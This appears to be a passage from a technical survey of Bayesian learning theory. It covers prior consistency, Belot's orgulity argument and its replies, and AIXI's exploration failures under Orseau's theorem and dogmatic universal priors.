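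### Why positive weight on the truth is enough

If the prior gives the true parameter positive weight, this cannot happen. The set on which Doob's theorem guarantees consistency has prior probability one, so it contains every parameter of positive weight. In the example, suppose we move a billionth of the weight from the cut-off distribution to the true one. A number of at least 20 will typically first appear only after hundreds of thousands of draws. Each draw favours the truth over the second hypothesis by a factor of about 2.8 on average (the geometric mean), and together they easily outweigh the small prior weight.

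A less demanding condition also works. Statisticians usually require the prior to give positive probability to the set of distributions within any given relative entropy of the truth. With finitely many outcomes, every distribution close enough to the truth has small relative entropy from it. With infinitely many, a distribution can be very close to the truth and still give zero probability to an outcome that will eventually occur, as the cut-off distribution does, which makes its relative entropy from the truth infinite. The prior can therefore give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth but too little to hypotheses that the data will never rule out.

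The universal mixture gives positive weight to every computable source, so Freedman's theorem does not rule out learning when the source is computable. But any prior can give positive weight to only countably many parameters. In Freedman's setting these form a meagre set, so this argument covers few parameters in the sense of Baire category.

Effective versions of both theorems clarify the role of positive weight. In a paper that first appeared in January 2025, Huttegger and colleagues consider computable priors on models in which suitable computable functions of the data converge to the parameter, as relative frequencies do. They show that such a prior is consistent at every parameter that is Schnorr random for it, at least for open sets that a program can list and whose prior probability is computable. They also prove a converse, but it relies on specially constructed models in which the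 likelihood breaks down at the parameter in question.

They show that the set of inconsistent pairs in Freedman's theorem is effectively comeagre. So near any prior and parameter, there is a computable prior that is inconsistent at some computable parameter, even though that prior is consistent at all its Schnorr random parameters. A computable parameter is Schnorr random for a computable prior only if the prior gives it positive weight. Otherwise, a program could list ever smaller neighbourhoods of the parameter with computable probabilities that tend to zero, and these neighbourhoods would form a Schnorr test that the parameter fails. The effective version of Doob's theorem therefore covers a computable true parameter only if the prior gives it positive weight.

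No computable prior gives positive weight to every computable parameter. For any computable prior, a program can compute a parameter of weight zero by choosing smaller and smaller regions whose prior probability shrinks to zero.

### Changing the topology

Belot regards the weak topology as extremely natural for sources, but notes that there are other natural choices and asks whether the results would survive under them. For strong merging, one can use absolute continuity to test the most obvious alternative, total variation. The distance between two sources is then

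$$\sup_A |\mu(A) - \nu(A)|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all events. This is a much stricter standard of closeness. Coins with biases 0.5 and 0.5001 are at distance 1, the maximum, because each gives probability one to a long-run frequency that the other considers impossible.

Under total variation, the sources with which ρ merges strongly form a nowhere dense set. The set is closed, because if a sequence of such sources converges to μ, any event with probability zero under ρ has probability zero under all of them, and therefore under μ. It also contains no open ball. Mixing any source in the set with a small probability ε of emitting a sequence that has probability zero under ρ gives a new source within ε of the old one, but ρ does not merge strongly with the new source. Belot's conclusion therefore also holds under total variation, in a stronger form.

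However, the failure in this argument may be very mild. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the data come from the original source, and ρ's probabilities still merge with the new source's. The new source counts as a failure only because the strong notion requires merging with probability one.

If we require only a positive probability of merging, the result depends on the topology. In the weak topology, a generic source assigns probability one to an event that has probability zero under ρ, so the probability of merging is zero. In total variation, mixing any source with ρ, with weight ε on ρ, gives a source within ε of the original that ρ has a positive chance of learning, because the mixture merges with ρ when the data come from the ρ component. A sufficiently small change in total variation cannot remove this chance, so the sources that ρ has some chance of learning form an open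 dense set, although the chance can be arbitrarily small.

Freedman's theorem also relies on the weak topology, here on the space of priors. The proof approximates a given prior by a finite mixture, but if the prior gives no single parameter positive weight, the mixture is at total variation distance 1 from it. By contrast, moving a weight of ε to the true parameter changes any prior by at most ε in total variation and makes it consistent at that parameter.

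## The dispute over Bayesian confidence in convergence

An agent that assigns probability zero to its own failure is certain that it will succeed. In 2013 Belot argued that this certainty, which he called "orgulity", an old word for pride, is a defect of Bayesianism. His argument concerns hypotheses about a whole infinite sequence, such as "there are only finitely many 1s". An agent whose prior is $P$, a probability measure on sequences, has credence (degree of belief) $P(H \mid x_{1:n})$ in a hypothesis $H$ after seeing the data $x_{1:n}$. The agent succeeds if this credence tends to 1 when $H$ is true of the sequence and to 0 when $H$ is false.

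### Why the agent is certain of success

Lévy's upward theorem implies that the agent succeeds with $P$-probability one, whatever $H$ is. The proof has three steps, and some replies to Belot depend on them.

First, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the first $m$ symbols, for some $m$, settle an event $C$ that agrees with $H$ except on an event $E$ with $P(E) < \varepsilon$. Once the data have settled $C$, the credence in $H$ differs from $C$'s truth value (1 or 0) by exactly the credence in $E$.

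Second, by Doob's maximal inequality, the probability that the credence in $E$ ever exceeds a threshold δ is at most $\varepsilon/\delta$. To prove this, one adds up the probabilities of all the strings at which the credence first exceeds δ. The credence in $H$ therefore stays within δ of the truth from step $m$ onwards with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon - \varepsilon/\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this probability is about 0.99.

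Third, letting ε shrink shows that, with probability one, the credence eventually stays within δ of the truth. This holds for each of δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and since a countable union of null sets is null, it holds for all of them at once.

The proof relies on countable additivity, which requires the probability of a countable union of disjoint events to equal the sum of their probabilities.

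### A hypothesis that keeps the agent guessing

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that there are only finitely many 1s. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to each of two processes. One tosses a fair coin for ever. The other stops after $N$ tosses, with probability $2^{-(N+1)}$ for $N = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, and emits 0s from then on. The first process makes $H$ false with probability one and the second makes it true. If the agent has seen $n$ symbols and the last 1 was at position $\ell$, Bayes' rule gives

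$$\frac{P(H \mid x_{1:n})}{P(\text{not } H \mid x_{1:n})} = \tfrac23 \cdot 2^{\,n - 2\ell} + \tfrac13 \cdot 2^{-n}.$$

Right after a 1, the odds on $H$ are $2^{-n}$. If only 0s follow, the odds soon double at almost every step and pass 1 at step $2\ell + 1$. Consider the sequence with 1s at positions 1, 11, 31, 71, 151 and so on, where each position is twice the previous one plus nine.

| Step | Latest symbols | Credence that there are finitely many 1s |
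| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | Nine 0s | 0.994 |
| 11 | A 1 | 0.0005 |
| 30 | Nineteen 0s | 0.994 |
| 31 | A 1 | 0.0000000005 |
| 70 | Thirty-nine 0s | 0.994 |

The sequence has infinitely many 1s, so the credence should tend to 0, but it returns to 0.994 before every new 1. Similarly, the credence swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 on a comeagre set of sequences, because the second player in the Banach–Mazur game can add a 1 on every turn and then enough 0s to raise the credence above 0.99.

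The agent gives this set probability zero, as Lévy's theorem requires. Under the fair coin, as we saw earlier, position $\ell$ is followed by $\ell$ zeros for only finitely many $\ell$. Under the other process, the sequence is eventually all 0s and the credence tends to 1.

Belot proves this for any countable dense set of sequences, such as the periodic ones, and any prior that is open-minded about that set. A prior is open-minded about $H$ if, after any data, some continuations raise the credence in $H$ to at least 1/2 and others lower it below 1/2. The fair-coin prior is not open-minded about our hypothesis, because it always gives the hypothesis credence 0. That credence is wrong only on the countable set of sequences with finitely many 1s. If an agent gave those sequences a little weight to fix this, its prior would be like the one above, with a comeagre failure set.

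No prior succeeds on every sequence. If new data can always push the agent's credence across 1/2, some sequence pushes it across infinitely often. If at some point no further data can do this, the credence stays on one side of 1/2 while both answers are still possible, so the agent is wrong on some continuation.

### The argument

Belot's argument has four premises:

1. According to Bayesianism, a rational agent has countably additive credences and updates them by conditioning.
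2. By Lévy's theorem, such an agent gives probability zero to its credence in $H$ failing to converge to the truth.
3. For some hypotheses and open-minded priors, the failure set is comeagre.
4. An agent who knows this may reasonably think that it has some chance of failing.

Bayesianism therefore rules out a reasonable opinion, and Belot concludes that it is flawed as an account of rationality. He objects that a Bayesian has to be certain of avoiding the failures. He does not object to the failures themselves, since he obtains analogous results for every method of guessing whether $H$ is true.

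Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. A Bayesian might dismiss the sequences in the failure set as sceptical scenarios, which an agent is entitled to ignore. Belot replies that nothing about these sequences stays hidden from the agent. The data eventually rule out any other sequence, and if the prior gives every string positive probability, the agent's credence concentrates around the true sequence. In our example, the agent sees every symbol and still cannot settle the question.

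A Bayesian might instead forbid open-minded priors. Belot asks us to imagine recording, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet's centre, and trying to learn whether the record is periodic. If the moon's motion is probably chaotic, a record that isn't periodic may still resemble a periodic one for long stretches, and a periodic record may be very complicated. Belot finds it implausible that rationality requires us to treat some finite record as settling the question, whatever data come later.

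### Whether category should guide belief

Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that topology is a theory of closeness and limits while probability is a theory of rational belief, so there is no reason to expect a general principle linking the two. He also questioned what the failure set represents. Zaffora Blando explains in *Pride and Probability* that Huttegger proposed a framework of metric Boolean algebras, which does not distinguish between events that only infinitely many observations could tell apart. In the usual construction of such an algebra, two events count as the same if they differ by a set of probability zero. The failure set has probability zero, so it counts as the impossible event, and the agent has no possibility of failure to be modest about.

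Belot's answer about sceptical scenarios also applies here. Finite data can distinguish any two sequences, and some sequences in the failure set are easy to describe, like the one in the table. Identifying the failure set with the impossible event also relies on the agent's own prior, and the dispute is about whether the agent should be so certain. But Huttegger is right that a set's being comeagre is not by itself a reason to believe that the data will fall in it.

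Cisewski and colleagues attribute to Belot a weaker requirement, that an agent never give a meagre set probability one, and a stronger one, that it give every meagre set probability zero. As we saw, the stronger requirement forces the agent to be certain that the frequency of 1s will never converge. Even the weaker one rules out the fair coin and every mixture of coins, because these give probability one to the set of sequences in which the frequency converges, and that set is meagre. Cisewski and colleagues propose a different standard of modesty, under which people who disagree should respond to new evidence in a way that can resolve their disagreements.

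Nielsen and Stewart reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that Belot asks for a permission, not an obligation. They compare his argument to one by the probabilist Bruno de Finetti about a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. De Finetti claimed only that an agent should be allowed to consider this lottery fair, not that everyone must. Countable additivity forbids it, because equal probabilities for all the tickets would add up to either zero or infinity instead of one. Similarly, Belot needs only the claim that an agent may sometimes give a comeagre failure set positive probability. The extreme opinions that Cisewski and colleagues derive do not follow from that claim.

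This reading fits Belot's text better, but it gives category a smaller role. If modesty is merely permitted, one could ask why it is permitted only when the failure set is comeagre, since an agent might also have doubts about a countable failure set, such as the fair-coin prior's. Nielsen and Stewart themselves say that a convincing argument would need to explain when and why confidence should depend on topology.

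### Giving up countable additivity

Other replies accept that some doubt is reasonable and change the theory of credence to allow it. Brian Weatherson favours imprecise credences. Adam Elga gives up countable additivity and keeps only finite additivity. This allows de Finetti's lottery to be fair, with every ticket having probability zero even though one is certain to win. In 2016 Elga argued that a prior that is finitely but not countably additive can give a comeagre failure set positive probability. Cisewski and colleagues disputed the details of his example but offered a corrected version.

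Nielsen and Stewart extend this reply. They prove that for any prior, some finitely additive prior gives the same probability to every event settled by finitely many symbols and gives probability one to every comeagre set. To construct it, they first take each event that differs from a finitely settled event by only a meagre set, and give it the finitely settled event's probability. This is consistent because, by Baire's theorem, two distinct finitely settled events differ by more than a meagre set. A standard extension argument then assigns probabilities to all other events.

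When the starting prior is the fair coin, the new prior gives the same next-symbol predictions but assigns probability 1 to the frequency of 1s oscillating forever. An equal mixture of the two priors also predicts like a fair coin, and it gives credence 1/2 to the frequency converging. This credence never changes, because both priors give every string the same probability. An agent with the mixed prior is therefore certain that it will never learn whether the frequency converges. This is a kind of humility, but it comes from treating all data as irrelevant to the question.

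Merely finitely additive credences can also mislead. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and probability 1/2 to a process that draws a position by de Finetti's lottery and emits a 1 there and 0s everywhere else. Its initial credence in "there is exactly one 1" is 1/2. After ten 0s this credence rises to about 0.999. When the first 1 arrives, at position $k$, the credence drops to zero and stays there, because the lottery gave that position probability zero and the coin gave the data probability $2^{-k}$. So if the hypothesis is true, the agent becomes certain that it is false, an outcome to which it initially gave probability 1/2. In *Deceptive Credences* (2021), Ruobin Gong, Joseph Kadane and colleagues object that giving up countable additivity allows credences to mislead.

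This objection is not decisive for someone who accepts the fourth premise. An agent that admits a chance of failing must have some way to fail, and becoming certain of a falsehood is one way. But the example shows that admitting that chance can have worse consequences than an occasional admission of doubt.

Giving up countable additivity does not automatically make an agent modest, either. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe show this with a small change to the example above in their September 2026 preprint, *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*. They keep the lottery's weight at 1/2, reduce the fair coin's to 1/4, and give the remaining 1/4 to a process that emits a single 1 at position $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. When the first 1 arrives, the credence in "there is exactly one 1" now falls only to 1/2, and it climbs back towards 1 as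 more 0s follow. The prior is still not countably additive, since this hypothesis has probability 3/4 while the probabilities of the individual positions sum to 1/4. Yet for every hypothesis, the agent is certain that its credence will converge to the truth.

Their main result concerns a stronger property, almost-uniform convergence. A prior has this property if, for every hypothesis and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a set of probability below $\varepsilon$ outside which the credence converges uniformly. Uniformly means that, for any desired accuracy, there is a single step after which the credence is that accurate on every sequence outside that set. In 2021 Michael Nielsen claimed that a prior has this property exactly when it meets two conditions, which correspond to the first two steps of the proof of Lévy's theorem. Every event must be close in probability to a finitely settled one,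 and the time at which a credence first passes a given threshold must have a countably additive distribution.

Khan and colleagues confirm that both conditions are necessary but prove that they are not sufficient, because the third step can still fail. Each accuracy may have a small set of exceptional sequences, but without countable additivity the union of these sets need not be small. In their counterexample, when the first 1 arrives at position $k$, the agent has credence $\eta_k$ in "there are at least two 1s". For any threshold, the lottery gives probability one to the positions where $\eta_k$ is below it, but $\eta_k$ does not tend to zero along any single set of positions with lottery probability one. The credences still converge with probability one, though not almost uniformly.

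If $\eta_k$ tends to zero in the ordinary sense, almost-uniform convergence holds again, even though the prior is still merely finitely additive. So some merely finitely additive agents are as confident as countably additive ones, even by this stronger standard. Khan and colleagues take no position on orgulity. Elga's reply requires only that some priors be modest, so it survives their results, but the results show that its success depends on which finitely additive prior the agent has.

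### Hypotheses for which success is generic

Zaffora Blando keeps countable additivity and asks how complex a hypothesis must be before Belot's problem arises. Her positive results require full support, meaning that the prior gives every string positive probability. Without full support, an agent can fail to converge to the truth even about a simple hypothesis. For example, an agent that is certain the first symbol will be 1 can fail on every sequence that begins with 0.

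The simplest case is a continuous quantity, meaning one that finite data determine to any desired accuracy. An example is the number whose binary expansion is the sequence. Once the data confine the quantity to a narrow range around its true value, the agent's estimate must also lie in that range, so the estimate converges to the true value for every sequence.

The next group, quantities of Baire class 1, includes every hypothesis that finite data can verify if true, every hypothesis that finite data can refute if false, and every hypothesis decidable in the limit, meaning that some method eventually settles on the right answer on every sequence. It also includes some numerical quantities, such as the greatest spread in a share's price over its whole history. Baire proved that a function in this class is continuous except on a meagre set. The argument for continuous quantities applies at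 each point of continuity, so convergence is generic.

The exceptions can be few, as with the hypothesis that the first 1 is immediately followed by another 1. Under a fair-coin prior, the credence stays at 1/2 forever on the sequence 0000…, where the hypothesis is false. On every other sequence, the digit after the first 1 shows whether the hypothesis is true.

Success may no longer be generic for hypotheses of Baire class 2, such as "there are only finitely many 1s". This hypothesis is a countable union of hypotheses of the form "there are no 1s after position $n$", each of which finite data can refute if it is false. Every sequence has sequences arbitrarily close to it that satisfy the hypothesis and others that don't, so the hypothesis's truth value is continuous nowhere.

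| Hypothesis | How data bear on it | Where credence converges to the truth, for priors with full support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tenth symbol is 1 | Ten symbols settle it | Everywhere |
| 0110 appears somewhere | Finite data can verify it | On a comeagre set |
| 0110 never appears | Finite data can refute it | On a comeagre set |
| There are only finitely many 1s | Finite data can do neither | On a comeagre set for the fair-coin prior, on a meagre set for open-minded priors |

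Zaffora Blando proves that every computable prior with full support has some class 2 hypothesis on which it succeeds only on a meagre set. The hypothesis is that the sequence is Martin-Löf random for the agent's own prior. The agent gives it credence 1 from the start and no data can change that, but generic sequences are not random. She finds similar examples at every higher level by using stronger notions of randomness. At class 2, the prior need not be computable. As we saw earlier, every prior gives some meagre set probability one. That set can be a countable union of closed sets, so the hypothesis that the sequence belongs to it is also class 2.

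These open-minded agents fail by changing their minds forever, whereas the agent in our example, which has a fair-coin prior, fails without ever changing its mind about whether the data are random. Belot's problem therefore also affects priors that are not open-minded in his sense.

For problems that programs can describe, Zaffora Blando also identifies sequences on which success is guaranteed. A sequence is 1-generic if, for every list of strings that a program can produce, it either begins with a string on the list or has a prefix that no string on the list extends. The 1-generic sequences form a comeagre set. In 2014 Rutger Kuyper and Sebastiaan Terwijn proved that every function in the effective version of Baire class 1 is continuous at every 1-generic sequence. Every agent with full support therefore succeeds on every effective class 1 problem on these sequences. If describing the problem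 requires an oracle for the halting problem, a stronger condition called 2-genericity guarantees success, and so on up a hierarchy.

Some quantities are computable on a set of sequences with probability one, but not on every sequence. For these quantities, Kurtz randomness is enough for convergence. A sequence is Kurtz random if it belongs to every set of probability one that consists of all continuations of the strings on some program's list. Unlike the Martin-Löf random sequences, the Kurtz random sequences form a comeagre set for any prior with full support. They also have probability one, so the two senses of "almost all" agree here.

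The positive results are less impressive for yes-or-no hypotheses than they may seem, because if the truth value of a hypothesis is continuous at a sequence, some finite prefix of that sequence settles the question. For example, a 1-generic sequence contains every finite string, so an agent testing whether it contains 0110 only has to wait for that string to appear. The generic successes at class 1 therefore require no extrapolation from the data, unlike learning that all ravens are black, as in Leike's example.

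### Hypotheses and predictions under a universal prior

The normalised universal mixture is a countably additive prior with full support, so both Belot's argument and Zaffora Blando's positive results apply to it. The mixture is open-minded about whether a sequence has finitely many 1s. Any string followed by 0s for ever, or by 1s for ever, is a computable sequence, so the mixture gives it positive probability. Credence in the hypothesis that there are finitely many 1s tends to 1 along the first sequence and to 0 along the second. The mixture therefore fails to converge to the truth on a comeagre set of sequences.

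The mixture's certainty of success is nevertheless better supported than that of an arbitrary prior. By Lévy's theorem, the failure set has probability zero under the mixture, and by domination it also has probability zero under every computable source. It contains no computable sequence. The 1s in the table's sequence follow a simple rule, so the mixture eventually gives the right answer on it, while the agent in our example never does. Someone who believes that the data come from a computable source can therefore share the mixture's confidence. Belot's objection still has force for someone who doubts this, because an agent with this prior cannot express that doubt by giving its own failure a positive probability.

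The dispute does not affect Solomonoff's error bound, which over any finite number of steps depends only on the probabilities of finite strings. Replacing the mixture with one of Nielsen and Stewart's modest priors that agrees with it on all finite strings would leave every prediction unchanged. An agent can also predict well without settling hypotheses about the infinite future. For example, the predictions of Laplace's rule converge to a coin's bias, even though the rule always assigns credence zero to the exact long-run frequency.

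Belot uses calibration to extend his objection to next-symbol predictions. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of snow each day. The forecaster is calibrated, in Belot's sense, if the average forecast minus the frequency of snow tends to zero, both over the days with forecasts of at least 1/2 and over the days with lower forecasts. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that every Bayesian forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated. But in the Banach–Mazur game, the second player can add long stretches in which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Every forecaster, open-minded or not, is therefore miscalibrated on a comeagre set. This set includes 1-generic sequences. On these, the universal mixture's credence in every effective class 1 hypothesis converges to the truth, but its forecasts of the next symbol remain miscalibrated.

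## What AIXI learns, and why it can still act badly

Solomonoff's theorem carries over from predictors to agents, but only for the actions the agent takes. AIXI therefore learns how much reward its own policy will earn, but it may never learn that another policy would earn more.

### Learning the value of one's own policy

Fix a policy π and let it act in an environment μ. The policy supplies a probability for each action and the environment supplies one for each percept. The product of these factors is the probability $\mu^\pi(h)$ of a history $h$. This makes $\mu^\pi$ a source in the earlier sense, with actions and percepts as its symbols. The mixture ξ and the policy π define $\xi^\pi$ in the same way. Since the policy's factors are the same in every environment, $\xi^\pi$ is the weighted sum of the sources $\nu^\pi$ with the original weights, and it dominates the true one:

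$$\xi^\pi(h) \ge w_\mu\, \mu^\pi(h).$$

By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, $\xi^\pi$ therefore merges strongly with $\mu^\pi$, so the agent learns to predict its whole future, as long as it keeps following $\pi$.

Convergence of values takes one more step. A policy's value is the expectation of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. If two probability measures differ by at most δ on every event, the expectations they give to such a quantity also differ by at most δ. Therefore, with $\mu^\pi$-probability one,

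$$V^\pi_\xi(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history before step $t$. This result is on-policy value convergence. Hutter proved a weaker version in 2005, in which the expected difference tends to zero, and Leike proved the version given here.

Weak merging is enough if the agent's effective horizon stays bounded. The effective horizon for a tolerance ε is the number of future steps that carry all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. With $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$, the next 44 steps always carry 99% of the remaining weight, so an agent that predicts 44 steps ahead correctly is nearly right about values. With $\gamma_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}$, the horizon grows with the agent's age, so accurate predictions over any fixed number of steps are not enough. At step 1,000, for example, it takes the next 99,000 steps to cover 99% of the remaining weight.

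### Actions not taken

The theorem compares the mixture's estimate of a policy's value with that policy's true value. To act well, the agent also needs $V^\pi_\mu$ to approach $V^*_\mu$, the value of the best policy in μ, and the proof does not show that it does. An early account of AIXI, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, took the mixture's convergence as a sign that AIXI "could behave optimally" in any computable environment. It also warned that error bounds like those for prediction cannot hold for any agent that acts.

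Suppose an agent has two buttons. Each press of the left button gives a reward of 0.5 until the agent first presses the right one. From then on, whatever it presses, the agent receives 0.9 at every step in environment A and 0 at every step in environment B. The agent's prior gives A weight 0.4 and B weight 0.6.

Pressing the right button has an expected value of

$$0.4 \cdot 0.9 + 0.6 \cdot 0 = 0.36,$$

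while pressing the left one for ever is worth 0.5. Pressing the left button for a while and then the right one gives a weighted average of these two numbers, so the best policy under the prior is never to press the right button. Both environments predict a reward of 0.5 for the left button, so the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6 whatever number of times the agent presses it. If A is the true environment, the agent predicts all its rewards perfectly and knows the exact value of its policy. It also loses 0.4 at every step and never finds out.

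Leike stresses that Bayesian agents do explore when exploring has the higher expected reward. But they may not explore enough to discover the best policy. For an example where exploring can have the higher expected reward, suppose that in B the right button led to only one step without reward, after which the agent could go back to the left one. With a discount factor of γ per step, trying the right button would be worth $0.36 + 0.3\gamma$, which is more than 0.5 if γ exceeds 0.47.

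### Asymptotic optimality

Since an agent has to learn before it can act well, we can't ask it to follow the best policy from the start. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed two standards for its behaviour in the long run. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every μ in the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0.$$

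It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall tends to zero:

$$\frac1n \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big[ V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \big] \to 0.$$

Lattimore and Hutter considered deterministic environments. When percepts are random, the limits must hold with $\mu^\pi$-probability one. The weak standard allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of time they take up tends to zero.

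Both standards compare the agent with the best policy available from its current history, including any damage it has already done. In the two-button example, pressing the right button at once is strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments. It earns 0.9 forever in A. In B it earns nothing, but no policy can do better from then on, so the shortfall is zero. Always pressing the left button has the higher expected reward under the prior, but it fails the standard in A. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent can count as optimal after entering a state of permanent misery. They think this problem seems unavoidable when environments can contain such states.

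Hutter conjectured that AIXI is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter report that the conjecture concerned weak asymptotic optimality, while *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as concerning strong asymptotic optimality. Laurent Orseau refuted both versions in 2010 by showing that AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal.

### Why a Bayesian agent stops exploring

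Orseau's theorem covers every Bayesian agent whose prior gives positive weight to every computable environment. Leike gives a short proof using on-policy value convergence.

In one environment μ, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1/2. Pressing the right button gives no reward and starts a waiting period without reward, after which both buttons work as before. If the agent presses the right button at step $t$, the wait is long enough to contain all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight.

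Suppose the agent presses the right button infinitely often in μ. Just before such a press at step $t$, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$, because nearly all the weight falls on steps without reward. These values tend to zero, so by on-policy value convergence the agent's own estimates at the same steps, $V^*_\xi(h_t)$, must tend to zero too.

Because μ is deterministic and has assigned probability 1 to every percept so far, its posterior weight never drops below its prior weight $w$. Pressing the left button forever is worth 1/2 in μ and at least 0 in every other environment, so the agent's best policy is always worth at least $w/2$ under the mixture. The estimates therefore cannot fall as far as the previous step requires, which is a contradiction. Hence there is a time $t_0$ after which the agent never presses the right button.

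Consider an environment ν that is identical to μ until $t_0$, after which the right button gives a reward of 1 at every press, with no waiting. ν is computable because a program can contain the number $t_0$, even if nobody can work out what it is. In ν the agent receives the same percepts as in μ and takes the same actions. At every step after $t_0$ it receives 1/2 when it could receive 1, so its average shortfall tends to 1/2.

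Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". For example, let μ have weight 1/2, and for each $k$ let an environment in which the right button starts to give reward at step $k$ have weight $2^{-(k+1)}$. If the agent tries the right button at step 10 and gets nothing, it can rule out the environments in which the button gives reward by then. The probability that the button will ever give reward falls to about one in a thousand, while another trial would lose the agent most of its remaining value. The same eventually happens under any other prior, because the weights have a finite sum and so the total weight of environments that change after step $k$ tends to zero as $k$ grows.

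Lattimore and Hutter compare the theorem to the inconsistency results for passive Bayesian learners, though the details are very different. The failures in Freedman's theorem can't occur if the prior gives the truth positive weight. Here the true environment ν also has positive weight, but the agent's actions produce no data that could distinguish it from μ.

### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's agent may explore for a long time before it stops, and it fails in an environment designed for the purpose. A badly chosen prior can prevent exploration from the first step and in quite ordinary environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a universal prior that makes AIXI follow any given computable policy π for as long as the expected reward from π stays above a threshold ε. They call it the dogmatic prior. Leike's thesis contains a slightly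 different version, which works as follows:

1. For each environment ν, define a second environment $\rho_\nu$. It behaves exactly like ν until the agent takes an action that π would not take, and from then on it gives reward 0 for ever.
2. Since π is computable, a program can check whether the agent has deviated. Each $\rho_\nu$ is therefore lower semicomputable and already belongs to AIXI's class.
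3. Move a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of each environment's weight to its punishing copy. Every environment keeps at least a fraction ε of its old weight, so the new prior is still universal. With ρ for the weighted sum of the copies, the new mixture is
$$\xi' = \varepsilon\,\xi + (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho.$$
4. As long as the agent follows π, each ν and its copy give the same percepts the same probabilities. The data therefore leave the shares of ξ and ρ at ε and $1-\varepsilon$.
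5. Compare the agent's options after a history $h$ that is consistent with π. Following π is worth $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, since ξ and ρ agree about it. Any other action is worth 0 under ρ and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε under the new mixture.

If $V^\pi_\xi(h) > \varepsilon$, the action π selects is the only optimal one. Suppose ε = 0.01 and π always presses a button that gives reward 0.5. The agent would ignore a second button that gives 0.9, because it values that button at no more than 0.01. A single positive reward after a deviation would rule out all the copies that punish deviation, but the agent never deviates.

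The threshold applies to π's expected reward under the original mixture ξ, which may at first differ from π's true value. On-policy value convergence makes this difference vanish over time. Leike and Hutter also show how to control the agent's early behaviour. Only finitely many histories are possible in the first $k$ steps, and π's expected reward under ξ is positive after each of them, so one can choose a threshold below all these values. The agent then copies π for $k$ steps. If $k$ is large enough, discounting makes the later steps nearly irrelevant, so AIXI's initial value is as close as desired to that of π in every environment, computable or not.

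The new prior does little harm to a predictor. With ε = 0.01, each hypothesis keeps at least a hundredth of its weight. For a source that had weight $2^{-20}$, Solomonoff's bound on the expected sum of squared errors rises from 6.93 to 9.23. The new universal machine needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the old one, so the invariance theorem guarantees that prediction changes little. But the same 7 bits can make an agent follow a bad policy for ever instead of the best one, and Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no such theorem for AIXI.

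A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do badly even at simple tasks. Suppose AIXI guesses the bits of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. With a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI also gets only a third right and earns 1/3 on average, whereas guessing at random would get half right. Similarly, when choosing among slot machines, it can get stuck on any machine with a positive expected payout. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at guessing bits if it cares only about the next reward. Its value under the dogmatic policy then falls to nearly zero whenever the policy's next guess is probably wrong, so the threat of losing all reward no longer deters it from guessing differently.

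Other universal priors fail in different ways. For example, an indifference prior makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. The prior's universal machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask and flips the agent's actions wherever the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so the agent's choices don't affect the probabilities of the first $m$ percepts.

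A third prior stops AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI that Hutter proposed, from taking any actions. AIXItl looks for proofs that a program never overestimates the value of its own policy, and follows the verified program with the highest value estimate. Leike describes a machine that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, while it runs. If it found one, it would make every program output a value estimate of 2, above the maximum of 1. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens and the machine works normally. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so AIXItl never verifies a program to follow.

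Leike and Hutter dismiss all these machines as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring short translations to and from a reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of that machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the stationary distribution this requires does not exist.

### Optimality by definition

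AIXI does have two other optimality properties. The first concerns a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. A policy's Legg–Hutter intelligence is its average value from the start over all environments, with the prior weights:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi.$$

AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value in ξ, so it scores highest if the measure uses AIXI's own weights. A policy with the highest score is also called balanced Pareto optimal.

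With other weights, AIXI may score very badly. Suppose that in one environment AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever, and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. If this environment has weight 0.999 and the other weights are scaled down to a total of 0.001, the prior is still universal, but AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every policy that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999. Even if the measure stays the same, AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum.

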